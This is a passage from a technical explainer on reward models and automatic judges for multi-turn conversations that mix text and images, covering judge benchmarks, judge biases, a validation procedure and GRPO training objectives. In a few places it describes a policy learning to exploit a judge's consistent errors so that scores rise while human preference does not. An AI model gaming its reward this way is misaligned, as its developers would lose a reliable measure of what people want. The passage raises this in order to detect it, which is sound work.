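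The *InterMT* project page suggests three reasons for the decline. The judge's ability to model long-term preferences may plateau, earlier turns may lose relevance as the topic moves on, and users' goals may become harder to separate from their tastes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these. It's also possible that conversations long enough to have late turns involve different tasks from shorter ones. Whatever the reason, a developer who wants to score eighth turns shouldn't rely on a judge trained on only the first three.

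### The released judge

The team released one of its judges as InterMT-Judge. The paper reports a 75% "consistency rate" with people and states that this beats most advanced commercial models, but it doesn't specify the test set. The *InterMT* model card describes a 3-billion-parameter judge that evaluates each turn and agrees with people 73.5% of the time. This figure therefore supports using InterMT-Judge on single turns, but it isn't evidence that the judge can rank whole conversations.

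The model card also describes a dataset of about 2,100 preference pairs, while the paper describes one of 32,459. The released judge may have been trained on an early version of the data, in which case training on the full dataset could produce a better judge.

Guessing between two replies would be right 50% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models were about 70% accurate, already close to the limit set by disagreement among labelers. InterMT's labelers agreed more often, so InterMT-Judge probably has more room to improve, although the agreement rates are not directly comparable because InterMT's is for scores on separate dimensions. At 75% accuracy, a reward model scores the wrong reply higher in one comparison out of four. The error rate could be higher during training, because replies from a single policy are often more alike than the replies in InterMT, which come from different models.

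### Why the easier label may be the worse reward

*InterMT* concludes from its judges' accuracy that turn-level modeling captures human values more effectively. Its main experiments don't use the judges to train a conversational model, and a policy trained with an accurate judge can still be poor if the labels the judge predicts measure the wrong thing. In the text experiments with MTPO, policies trained on conversation-level preferences beat policies trained with single-turn methods.

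An example with invented numbers shows how accuracy can mislead. Suppose a turn-level judge picks the reply people prefer 80% of the time, and the preferred reply leads to the better conversation 65% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge picks the reply that leads to the better conversation with probability

$$0.80 \times 0.65 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.59$$

A conversation-level judge that is only 65% accurate would be the better guide. But if the preferred reply leads to the better conversation 90% of the time, the turn-level judge would be 74% accurate, making it the better guide.

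The first case seems more likely for open requests such as the concert poster, where an attractive guess can lead to two turns of corrections. The second seems more likely for requests that specify everything, such as moving the vase and changing nothing else. A developer can find out which case applies by collecting two choices for each pair of conversations, one between the first replies and one between the whole conversations. The cheapest collection design in the previous section provides both.

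Conversation-level labels also have a weakness, because they depend on which model continues the conversation. In InterMT, strong models wrote the replies, but a weaker policy might ask the same good clarifying question and then ignore the answer.

### Combining the two signals

*InterMT* leaves methods that use both kinds of label to future work. One option is to keep the short input of the prefix loss but take the label from the conversation. When two conversations split at one reply, the judge is given the shared history and the two replies. It is trained to predict which conversation people preferred. Its score estimates a reply's long-run value, the Q-value, up to a constant that depends on the history. IterPO does something similar in text, using recorded outcomes instead of human choices.

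The judge is not given the turns after the split, so chance differences in those turns add noise. Labeling several continuations of each reply would reduce this noise. InterMT's chain pairs split at the first reply, so a developer needs new comparisons to score later turns this way.

A second option is to treat the score of a conversation as the sum of its turn scores,

$$R(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t)$$

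and to train r on both kinds of label at once. The total loss is the prefix loss plus λ times the chain loss, with R as the conversation's score and λ as the weight of the conversation-level labels.

In the concert poster example, suppose the finished poster with invented details scores 3 at turn one and the rough layout with a question scores 2. Turn-level labels never compare later replies across the two branches, so a judge trained on them alone could give those replies an average of 0 in both. The totals would then be 3 and 2, which favors the branch with invented details, but the conversation-level label prefers the other branch. The judge can satisfy both labels by keeping the one-point lead at turn one and lowering the later scores in the first branch relative to those in the second. For example, scores of 3, 1, 1 and 2, 3, 3 give totals of 5 and 8. The conversation-level labels provide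 a common baseline for scoring later replies across branches, which turn-level labels lack.

A developer who sums turn scores assumes that people judge a conversation by adding up its turns. People may instead care mostly about the final picture, or reject a whole conversation because of one serious mistake. A sum of positive scores also favors long conversations, although most users would rather get a poster in two turns than in five. Style coherence depends on the whole conversation, so it needs an additional term. The developer can check the assumption by testing whether the sum predicts held-out conversation-level choices as well as a judge that reads the whole conversation.

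The simplest option is to train two judges, one on turns and one on whole conversations, and use a weighted average of their scores. This requires no new loss, but someone has to choose the weight. They should do so with a small experiment in which people compare conversations from policies trained with different weights, because comparing the judges' accuracies won't show which weight is right.

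### Long inputs with many images

The judges in *InterMT* accept at most 8,192 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL uses one token for each 28-by-28-pixel square, so a 1,024-by-1,024 image takes about 1,370 tokens. At that size, the 5.33 images in an average InterMT conversation would take about 7,300 tokens and leave fewer than 900 for the text. A conversation with six such images wouldn't fit. Cutting off the beginning would remove the opening question and any standing rules, and cutting off the end would remove the reply the judge has to score.

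Halving the width and height of each picture reduces it to about 320 tokens. This solves the space problem but can hide the small changes that accumulate over a conversation, such as an altered wood grain. A better compromise is to keep the latest two pictures at full size, since the judge has to compare them, and shrink the older ones. Any older picture the user refers back to should also stay at full size.

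Training the judge doesn't much improve its ability to detect visual details. InterMT froze the vision encoder, which turns pixels into features, and trained only the language model and the layer that connects the two. If the encoder produces almost the same features for the original and the altered table, the judge can't learn to prefer the original, however many labels it receives. Developers should check whether the judge can detect small flaws before collecting labels about them.

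Turn-level scoring also takes less compute. Suppose the policy samples 16 replies of 1,500 tokens each to a 6,000-token history. Scoring them separately means processing 120,000 tokens, but if the judge processes the history once and reuses the result, the total is 30,000. Whole conversations that diverge after the opening question share almost no tokens, so the judge has to process each one in full.

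### What a single score hides

Suppose one reply has a perfect picture but names the wrong color in its text, while another has correct text and a botched picture. A reward model could give both the same mediocre score. That score doesn't indicate whether the policy should change its text or its images.

Separate scores for text, images and consistency would help, and InterMT's nine dimensions provide labels for them. But a consistency score alone doesn't show whether the text or the image is wrong. If the text puts a vase on the left and the image shows it in the middle, a developer can only tell which is wrong from the user's request. Pairs of responses that differ only in their text or only in their images would be more informative. InterMT's pipeline generates several candidate images for every placeholder, so a developer could keep the text, swap the image and ask people to choose again,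 knowing that any difference in preference came from the image.

A more flexible approach is to tell the reward model what to look for. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, add a criterion in plain language to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c, x, y_w) - r(c, x, y_l)\big)$$

Here c is the criterion, x the prompt, and y_w the reply that is better by that criterion. The same two replies can appear twice in the training data with opposite labels. For example, the first reply might be better by the criterion "the stripes match the jug", and the second by "the table is unchanged".

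The training set combines 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 that have a stated criterion. For each of the latter, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favored one reply in an existing pair, and three other models checked that the preference label followed from the criterion. Jin and colleagues then trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model that handles text, images and audio, with the criterion in the system message and the vision and audio encoders frozen. They trained a second version, which writes a critique before it decides, on only 3% of the data.

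For testing, three doctoral students labeled 3,725 pairs in nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The trained model chose correctly 73.7% of the time when one reply had to win and 65.4% when ties were allowed. With ties allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.5% without any special training, so the advantage of Jin and colleagues' model is more that developers can run it themselves than that it beats large commercial models.

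None of the nine tasks involves a reply that mixes text and images. The closest is image editing, which was among the hardest for existing models and is not one of the four task types in the training data. The method could still apply to conversations, using as the criterion a rule from the first turn, such as "everything added must be blue", or one of InterMT's dimensions. If one reply had the better picture and the other was more consistent with earlier turns, the pair would yield two training examples instead of one label that mixes both criteria. For testing, *Multi-Crit* (2026) provides human judgments on several criteria per pair, whereas earlier benchmarks for multimodal judges had one overall label.

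*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model to write out its reasons before scoring an image. The model grades four aspects from 1 to 4: whether the image follows the instruction, whether an edit preserves the source image, whether the result looks physically plausible, and whether any text in the image is correct.

A larger model wrote the critiques, so people didn't have to. It received pairs of images along with the human choice and explained that choice. It then had to recover the choice from its explanation without seeing the label, and about 72% of the explanations passed. The smaller model learned to produce such explanations without being given the label. Its accuracy on the editing pairs of the Multimodal RewardBench 2 benchmark was 70.3%, compared with 61.7% before training and 65.6% for a version that only imitated the larger model.

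Wang and colleagues also used their reward model to train image generators. The pictures kept their quality, whereas training with a single-score reward model made them visibly worse even as the reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues credit the written reasons, which make it harder to give a high score without visible evidence. That is plausible, but the reward models also differed in their training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. For a conversation, the most useful of the four aspects is whether the edit preserves the source image. But the source at turn three is the picture the generator made at turn two, so a perfect score would also reward preserving that picture's mistakes. To catch them, the judge would also need the original picture.

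Few reward models exist for interleaved replies. *IntJudge-8B*, built on Qwen2-VL-7B, compares answers that mix text and images and agrees with people 82.4% of the time, about 11% better than GPT-based judges on the same test. *Unison-Judge*, based on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, separately scores each of a unified model's answers to a list of sub-questions, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. But it serves as a benchmark's automatic judge, so a developer would have to check it against human choices before using it as a reward. Of these models, only InterMT-Judge was trained on human preferences from multi-turn conversations with interleaved text and images. A developer starting today could train a newer base model on InterMT's labels, with separate scores for text, images and consistency, and add conversation-level preference labels for the policy's own replies.

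## Testing automatic judges against human preferences

The policy's replies change with every round of training, so human labels go out of date and new ones cost money. A cheaper option is to show a strong general model the conversation, two replies and the labelers' guidelines, and ask it which reply is better. Two benchmarks with human labels test whether such a judge can replace people, and the same models get very different results on them.

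### What counts as good enough

Human labelers disagree with one another, so a sensible standard for an automatic judge is whether it does as well as one more labeler. GPT-5 almost met that standard in *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of image generation from several reference images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, and people's ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with one another.

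Researchers often compare a judge with the majority vote of several people but compare people with one another in pairs, which can make the judge look better than it is. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the judge came out ahead of people this way, and the researchers warn that the two figures aren't comparable because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose three labelers and a judge each pick the better reply 80% of the time, independently. Any two labelers agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the labelers' majority 74% of the time because that majority is right 90% of the time. The judge appears six points better than a person even though they are equally accurate. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), a study of photo critiques, avoids this problem by comparing each judge with each human annotator separately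 and averaging the results.

Some agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides chose independently at their usual rates. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of text conversations, pairs of judges agreed on 94–96% of items. But about 90% of the items that went to a judge passed, so the judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance, and kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. When a judge chooses between two replies that are equally likely to be the better one, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

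How closely a judge must agree with humans also depends on what it is used for. The judges in *ComplexIF* ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, because disagreements over single items average out. Each training pair gets only one verdict, so a judge that is reliable enough to rank models may be too noisy to label training data.

One-sided errors are worse than random ones because a policy can learn to exploit them. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) took this into account when choosing a judge for legal research answers. It chose GPT-5.4, which had a kappa of 0.715 with experts, over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest at 0.726. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed answers 1.3 times as often as it wrongly passed them, while the same ratio was above three for the Gemini and Claude judges.

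### InterMT-Bench

InterMT-Bench, introduced in *InterMT*, uses human labels from that dataset to test six models as judges. It has three tasks:

- In scoring evaluation, the judge scores turns and whole conversations from 0 to 3 on the same nine dimensions as the labelers. The main measure is the Pearson correlation with human scores, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one.
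- In pair comparison, the judge picks the better of two turns or two conversations on each dimension, with no ties.
- In crucial step recognition, the judge explains which steps of a conversation mattered most and whether the user's original task got done.

The table shows averages over the dimensions for the first two tasks. The first number in each cell is for a verdict alone, and the second is for a verdict with written reasons.

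| Judge | Score correlation, turns | Score correlation, conversations | Pair accuracy, turns (%) | Pair accuracy, conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.242 / 0.228 | 0.153 / 0.156 | 50.3 / 51.4 | 52.8 / 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.218 / 0.229 | 0.122 / 0.191 | 53.1 / 53.9 | 54.9 / 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 0.194 / 0.215 | 0.176 / 0.178 | 52.1 / 52.0 | 53.2 / 53.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.209 / 0.196 | 0.141 / 0.161 | 53.5 / 53.6 | 52.6 / 52.1 |
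| o4-mini | 0.209 / 0.214 | 0.115 / 0.189 | 53.7 / 53.0 | 51.7 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.186 / 0.181 | 0.101 / 0.086 | – | – |

The best correlation is 0.242, so that judge's scores account for about 6% of the variance in people's scores. In pair comparison, every judge is within five points of random guessing.

*InterMT* concludes that models judge single turns better than whole conversations. The scoring results support this, since the correlation is higher for turns in all twelve cases. The pairwise results don't support it, since accuracy is higher for turns in five cases and for conversations in the other five, and the overall averages are 52.7% for turns and 52.5% for conversations.

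Averaged over the ten pairwise results, the judges were right 54.8% of the time about which turn had the better-looking image, but only 50.7% of the time about contextual coherence. Coherence is the turn-level dimension that depends most on reading the history, and the judges did little better than chance on it.

In crucial step recognition, by contrast, the best result was 4.38 out of 5, which *InterMT* calls near-human. GPT-4o graded each explanation against one written by a person, and three human experts reviewed each grade. A grade counted only if the experts agreed closely enough on it. The stronger models went through the conversation turn by turn before reaching a conclusion, while the weaker ones gave general answers.

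This result is less encouraging than it looks because preference training needs models that can score conversations. Crucial step recognition is also one of the nine scoring dimensions, and there the correlations between the judges' scores and people's ranged from −0.02 to 0.35. A model can thus explain which steps matter when drawing a cat and still fail to score how well a given conversation carried them out.

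### How a judge can match many scores and still correlate weakly

GPT-4o gave the same contextual coherence score as people 79% of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.28. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people's text quality scores 83% of the time, with a correlation of 0.17.

An automatic judge can match most human scores but correlate weakly with them when most replies deserve the same score. Suppose people give 80 of 100 replies a 3 and the other 20 a 2. A judge gives 90 replies a 3 and ten a 2, but people also gave a 2 to only four of those ten. The judge and the people agree on 74 high scores and four low ones, a 78% match. But the correlation is 0.17 and kappa is 0.15, because the judge missed 16 of the 20 flawed replies. A judge that gave every reply a 3 would match 80% of the scores without finding any of the flawed replies.

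The same problem may affect the human benchmark. InterMT's labelers agreed on about 85% of turn-level judgments, but this figure isn't corrected for chance either. If most scores were 3, some of this agreement would be expected by chance.

When a judge's ratings are nearly all the same, small disagreements can produce a low correlation even if the judge is good. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), ratings from Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.80 overall but −0.03 on arithmetic, where the ratings hardly varied. This could partly explain InterMT's low correlations, but its near-chance pairwise results point to a real weakness.

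A judge's scores can also correlate well with human scores without matching them. If a judge always scored one point above people, the correlation would be perfect and no scores would match. InterMT reports a milder version, high-score bias, in which models score whole conversations generously. Adding the same amount to every score does no harm when a developer only compares replies. Generous scoring does harm at the top of the scale, where a good conversation and a mediocre one both get a 3.

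The bias can also vary by criterion. In *ImageEdit-R1* (2026), GPT-4o gave edited pictures an average of 3.43 out of 4 for carrying out the request, while people gave 2.84. For preserving the rest of the picture, it gave 2.26 out of 3 and people gave 2.73. Subtracting one constant from every score therefore wouldn't correct the bias, so a developer has to check each criterion separately.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

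Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, found much better judges. Their benchmark has 1,000 pairs of replies for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, writing interleaved replies, and reasoning about images, sometimes with sketches. The paired replies come from 23 models and agents.

For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues first removed easy pairs. Nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, judged every pair in both orders. If at least 90% of these 18 verdicts favored the same reply, the team dropped the pair. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair without knowing which models had produced the replies. The team also discarded pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, pairs with an average rating near the middle of the scale, and ties. About half of the annotated pairs remained.

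On the interleaved pairs left after filtering, annotators agreed with one another 95.2% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators' majority choice 76.4% of the time and GPT-5 74.4%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the difference between the two judges may be noise. Both are far behind people, but the filtering widened that gap by removing pairs that were easy for the models and pairs that were hard for people. The 95.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people would agree on ordinary replies.

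The source of the replies also matters. Each judge did better when two different models had written the replies than when both came from the same model:

| Judge, on interleaved replies | Same model (%) | Different models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.7 | 76.4 |

In training, all the replies come from one policy, so the left column is the better guide to how a judge will perform there.

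A judge with an accuracy between 70% and 80% can still be useful. Hu and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight replies in a knockout tournament. When GPT-5 was the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45%. Judges with higher scores on the benchmark also tended to choose better replies, with correlations above 0.8 for every task. However, the judge's mistakes are a bigger risk in training than in choosing among eight finished replies, because thousands of updates can teach a policy to exploit them.

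Asking the same judge several times helps little. With a majority vote over nine verdicts, the GPT and Gemini judges gained about one point and the Qwen3-VL judges gained nothing. Voting removes random errors, so most of the remaining errors are probably consistent.

### The bias towards replies with images

In the reasoning task, GPT-5 made a consistent error on pairs where one reply had text and images and the other had only text. Annotators had checked the reasoning and answers, so the preferred reply was the one they had found correct. GPT-5 picked the preferred reply 88.2% of the time when it contained images, but only 38.9% of the time when it was text only, which is worse than guessing.

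If the better reply had images in half the pairs, GPT-5 would choose the reply with images three times out of four, a bias that its overall accuracy of about 64% would hide. GPT-4.1 was more biased. On pairs where both answers were correct but one had faulty reasoning, it was right 93% of the time when the better reply had images and 10% when it didn't. Gemini 3 Pro was much less biased, with a gap of 15 to 18 points between the two cases, depending on the type of error.

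If this bias carries over to conversations, a judge would favor replies that add a picture even when a sentence may be enough, such as when a user asks which flowers would suit the vase. A policy trained on its judgments would learn to draw whenever it could. The experiment used reasoning problems, so a developer would have to test whether the bias is as strong for everyday requests.

Judges may also favor a reply for its image without checking the image against the text. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that fail to penalize false claims about an image, even when they correctly answer a direct question about the same detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links a related failure to judges giving too much weight to how informative the text is. A reply could then win because it has a picture and a detailed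 description, even if that description is wrong. In *Omni-RewardBench*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models as judges and listed misperceived inputs and the dominance of one modality among the common failures.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Three judges appear in both benchmarks. The table shows their accuracy on InterMT-Bench (without written reasons) and on the interleaved pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

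| Judge | InterMT-Bench, turns (%) | InterMT-Bench, conversations (%) | Multimodal RewardBench 2, interleaved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 52.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 53.2 | 75.1 |

InterMT tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show the same pattern. It would be natural to blame the conversations, because Multimodal RewardBench 2 has no multi-turn conversations. Each of its interleaved pairs consists of two replies to one prompt, and Hu and colleagues leave multi-turn interactions to future versions. But the benchmarks differ in several other ways, and any of these could contribute:

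- Consensus filtering. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which people were unsure. InterMT's labelers could withdraw invalid pairs, but otherwise they had to choose, however close the two options were. The removal of easy pairs works in the opposite direction and makes Multimodal RewardBench 2 harder.
- Length. A judge in InterMT-Bench may have to read five or more turns and several images before it reaches the relevant detail.
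- Label noise. More of InterMT's labels may be wrong or arbitrary, which limits the accuracy that any judge can reach.
- The question. InterMT asks for a separate choice on each dimension, while Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses one overall preference. People may find it easier to say which reply they prefer than which has the more coherent style.

A rough calculation suggests that label noise explains only part of the gap. If two labelers make independent errors and agree 82% of the time, each is right about 90% of the time. A judge with a true accuracy of 67%, like GPT-4.1, would then appear to be right 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 64% of the time. Its score would fall to 55% only if more than a third of the labels were wrong. InterMT-Judge agrees with people 73.5% of the time on single turns, which also suggests that the labels contain a learnable pattern that the prompted judges missed, although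 some of it may be the labelers' own conventions.

To isolate the effect of conversation length, researchers would need to give the same judge the same pair of replies with and without the earlier turns, and have people label both versions.

### Judges released in 2026

The judges in InterMT-Bench date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are better, but most of the evidence concerns single images. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, trained an open Qwen3-VL model to first describe the images, then list the claims in each reply and check them against its descriptions before giving scores. This raised the model's average on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.5% to 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. It scored 73.5% on interleaved replies, below Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4%. Its training data covered image generation, editing and reasoning but had no separate set of interleaved replies.

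Kumar and colleagues also had to correct a strong position bias, a preference for a reply because of where it appears. During training, the model picked the first reply about twice as often as the second, although each was equally likely to be the better one. They rewarded the model for reversing its verdict when the replies were swapped, and the imbalance almost disappeared. InterMT's team had seen the same bias in its judges.

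A reward model that scores each reply separately can't have this bias, but it may be less accurate. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), such a model reached 59.9% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, while the same underlying model reached 64.6% when prompted to compare the two replies.

For image editing, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 75.4% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 with a 9-billion-parameter judge that writes its own criteria for each request, about level with Gemini 3 Pro's 74.9%. But Gemini 3 Pro scores 87.1% on the editing pairs in *GEditBench v2* (2026). A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose, and developers can't expect a figure from one benchmark to hold for another set of replies.

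A judge's performance also depends on the criterion. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 out of 1 when judging whether an edit followed the instruction, but 0.60 for visual consistency and 0.45 for visual quality. The two lower scores suggest that it would often miss state contamination in a long conversation.

Judges agree with people most when they answer specific questions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered yes-or-no checklists about generated images and agreed with the majority of five people 85.3% of the time (kappa 0.64). Meng and colleagues had a judge rate pictures from multi-turn sessions on IMUG-Bench's checklists, and its scores had an average correlation above 0.8 with those of two people. That correlation is far higher than any in InterMT-Bench, partly because "is the vase at the left end of the table?" is an easier question than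 "how good was this conversation?" The pictures also came from models of very different ability, and the resulting range of quality raises the correlation. Still, checking explicit requirements looks like the first part of the labelers' work that a judge could take over.

### A procedure for checking a judge

A published score can help a developer choose candidates, but the decisive test uses the developer's own conversations:

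1. Have people label pairs of replies from the current policy, and keep these pairs out of the judge's training data. At 75% accuracy, 400 pairs give a margin of error of about four points. At least three people should label each pair, so that the developer can compare the judge with individual labelers.
2. Run the judge on every pair in both orders. Suppose it picks the same reply both times for 70 of 100 pairs, and 56 of those choices match the human ones. Its accuracy over both orders is 71%, but it is 80% on the 70 consistent pairs. The developer can accept those verdicts and send the other 30 pairs to people.
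3. Split the results by modality. Pairs in which only one reply has an image need two separate figures, one for when people preferred the image and one for when they preferred the text. A large gap between the two disqualifies the judge from deciding when the policy should draw, even if its overall accuracy is good.
4. Split the results by turn, and report whole conversations separately. Then hide the earlier turns and run the judge again on pairs where people said the history mattered. If its accuracy stays the same, it isn't using the history.
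5. Add pairs with planted errors. *RankJudge* (2026) does this for text conversations by inserting controlled mistakes. For images, a developer could take a good third reply in the vase conversation and swap in a picture with the vase back in the middle of the table, leaving the text unchanged. The correct verdict is then known without further labeling.
6. Compare score distributions if the judge gives scores. The developer should look at the average, the spread and the share of top marks for each criterion, next to the human figures, and report kappa or a correlation along with the percentage of matches.
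7. Label a fresh sample after each round of training. If the judge's scores keep rising while people's preferences don't, the policy has probably found a weakness in the judge.

Measuring the judge's agreement with people in each group takes more labels than measuring it overall. A group of 100 pairs has a margin of error of more than eight points, so a developer who cares about mixed pairs at late turns should collect extra ones. If the judge passes in only some groups, it can still be used for those. For example, it might label pairs of edited pictures by itself while people continue to choose between a picture and a clarifying question.

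## Updating text and image generation from one reward

A judge can give a single score to a reply that contains both text and images, but a hybrid model such as BAGEL generates text as tokens and images by refining noise. To train both from that score, GRPO has to compare the probability of each generation step before and after an update. The model already computes these probabilities for text, but for images researchers first have to add randomness to the refinement steps so that each one has a probability to compare.

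### The probability ratio for text

GRPO samples its replies from a frozen copy of the policy, π_old, and then updates the live policy π. For token y_k, which follows the context c and the earlier tokens y_<k, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi(y_k \mid c, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_k \mid c, y_{<k})}$$

and the update tries to increase

$$\ell(\rho, A) = \min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

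where A is the reply's advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, the reply has an advantage of 1, and the old policy gave the word "left" a probability of 0.50. Raising that to 0.60 brings the ratio to 1.2. Above that, ℓ stays at 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from making the word still more likely. Clipping thus limits how far one batch of replies can move the policy.

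### Why the image steps must be random

Flow matching starts from random noise, but every later step is deterministic. Given the same noisy picture, the old model can produce only one next picture, and the updated model will almost always produce a slightly different one, so there is no useful ratio of their probabilities to compute.

A 2025 method called Flow-GRPO solves this by adding a little fresh noise at each step. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, derive the resulting probabilities. Let x_t be the picture at noise level t, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. Let v be the direction the network predicts, here measured from the image towards the noise. A step of size h is then

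$$x_{t-h} = \mu + \sigma_t \sqrt{h}\, z, \qquad \mu = x_t - h\left[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big)\right]$$

where z is fresh noise and σ_t controls its strength. With σ_t = 0, this is the ordinary flow-matching step. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, so the extra term removes some old noise to make room for the new. In theory, the finished pictures keep the same distribution as before.

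The next picture now follows a normal distribution around μ, and each denoising step has a ratio like that of a token:

$$\rho_t^{\mathrm{img}} = \frac{p(x_{t-h} \mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-h} \mid x_t)} = \exp\left(\frac{\|x_{t-h}-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-h}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h}\right)$$

For example, suppose the old model generated one value in the image by adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to a mean of 0.50, and the sampled value was 0.60. If an update moves the mean to 0.52, the ratio of the sampled value's new probability density to its old one is exp(0.50 − 0.32) ≈ 1.20. A positive advantage pulls the mean towards the sampled value, and a negative one pushes it away.

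### The joint objective in UniGRPO

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, combine the two ratios for a model that writes out a plan for a picture and then draws it. A reward model scores only the finished picture, but both the plan and the picture get the resulting advantage A_i. With G replies, n_i text tokens in reply i, and a set T of denoising steps used for training, the objective is

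$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} \ell(\rho_{i,k}, A_i) + \frac{\lambda}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \ell(\rho^{\mathrm{img}}_{i,t}, A_i)\right]$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues set λ to 1. Each inner sum is an average, so a 200-token plan and a picture with three trained steps carry equal weight. The team trains on only three of the 25 denoising steps and leaves the others deterministic, which saves computation.

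An image contains many thousands of values, and the log ratios between the new and old models' probabilities add up across them. For steps sampled from the old model, the total log ratio is below zero on average whenever the two models differ. The ratio therefore seldom reaches the upper clipping limit, and the policy can move too far towards high-scoring images. Liu and colleagues correct this by shifting and rescaling the log ratio before clipping.

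They also made two changes with later multi-turn training in mind. One was to leave classifier-free guidance out of training. Image generators usually rely on this technique, which runs the network with and without the prompt at every step and amplifies the difference. Editing needs at least three runs per step, and the computation adds up over a conversation. Training without guidance gave equal or better results, as long as they switched it back on for evaluation.

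The second change replaces the KL penalty on denoising steps with an unweighted squared difference between the two models' predicted directions. The KL divergence weights this squared difference by the inverse of the noise variance, so the penalty is weakest at the noisiest steps. With the KL penalty, grid patterns appeared in the pictures by training step 250. With no penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell as the pictures became oversaturated. The unweighted penalty avoided both problems.

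UniGRPO starts from a version of BAGEL fine-tuned on an internal dataset. Its reward model was trained on user preferences to score how well an image matches its prompt. This makes UniGRPO a form of preference training, but each episode has only one prompt and one image.

### The joint objective in CLEAR

Hao and colleagues reverse the order, so that the picture comes before the text that earns the reward. BAGEL receives a blurred, dark or otherwise damaged photo and a question about it. It can answer directly, or first generate a restored version and then answer. Their method, interleaved GRPO, minimises

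$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}$$

Apart from the penalties, the two losses are the negatives of the text and image averages in UniGRPO's objective. If the model answers without generating a picture, only the text loss applies. If it generates one, each update replays one of the 30 denoising steps, chosen at random. On average, this gives the same loss as using all 30 steps and takes far less memory.

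The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\mathrm{answer}} + 0.10\,R_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.15\,R_{\mathrm{decision}}$$

A language model compares the answer with a reference answer, and no part of the reward scores how the picture looks. The decision term is positive if the model generated a picture and answered correctly, negative if it skipped the picture and answered wrongly, and zero otherwise. A correct answer therefore gets a higher reward with a picture than without one. Even so, the trained model generated pictures for only 5% of mildly damaged photos and 36% of badly damaged ones. In a chat assistant, however, the same term could encourage unnecessary pictures.

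This is a single-turn task too, and the reward is a correct answer, not a human preference.

### A decision process with two levels

*Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) extends joint training to replies that alternate several times between text and pictures. Its method, BRAID, describes such a reply at two levels. At the upper level, each text chunk or picture is one large action a_k, and the state s_k contains the question and all earlier chunks and pictures. The reward is given after the final answer.

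At the lower level, a text chunk consists of tokens and a picture consists of denoising steps. The log probability of the whole reply τ is the sum over both kinds of small action:

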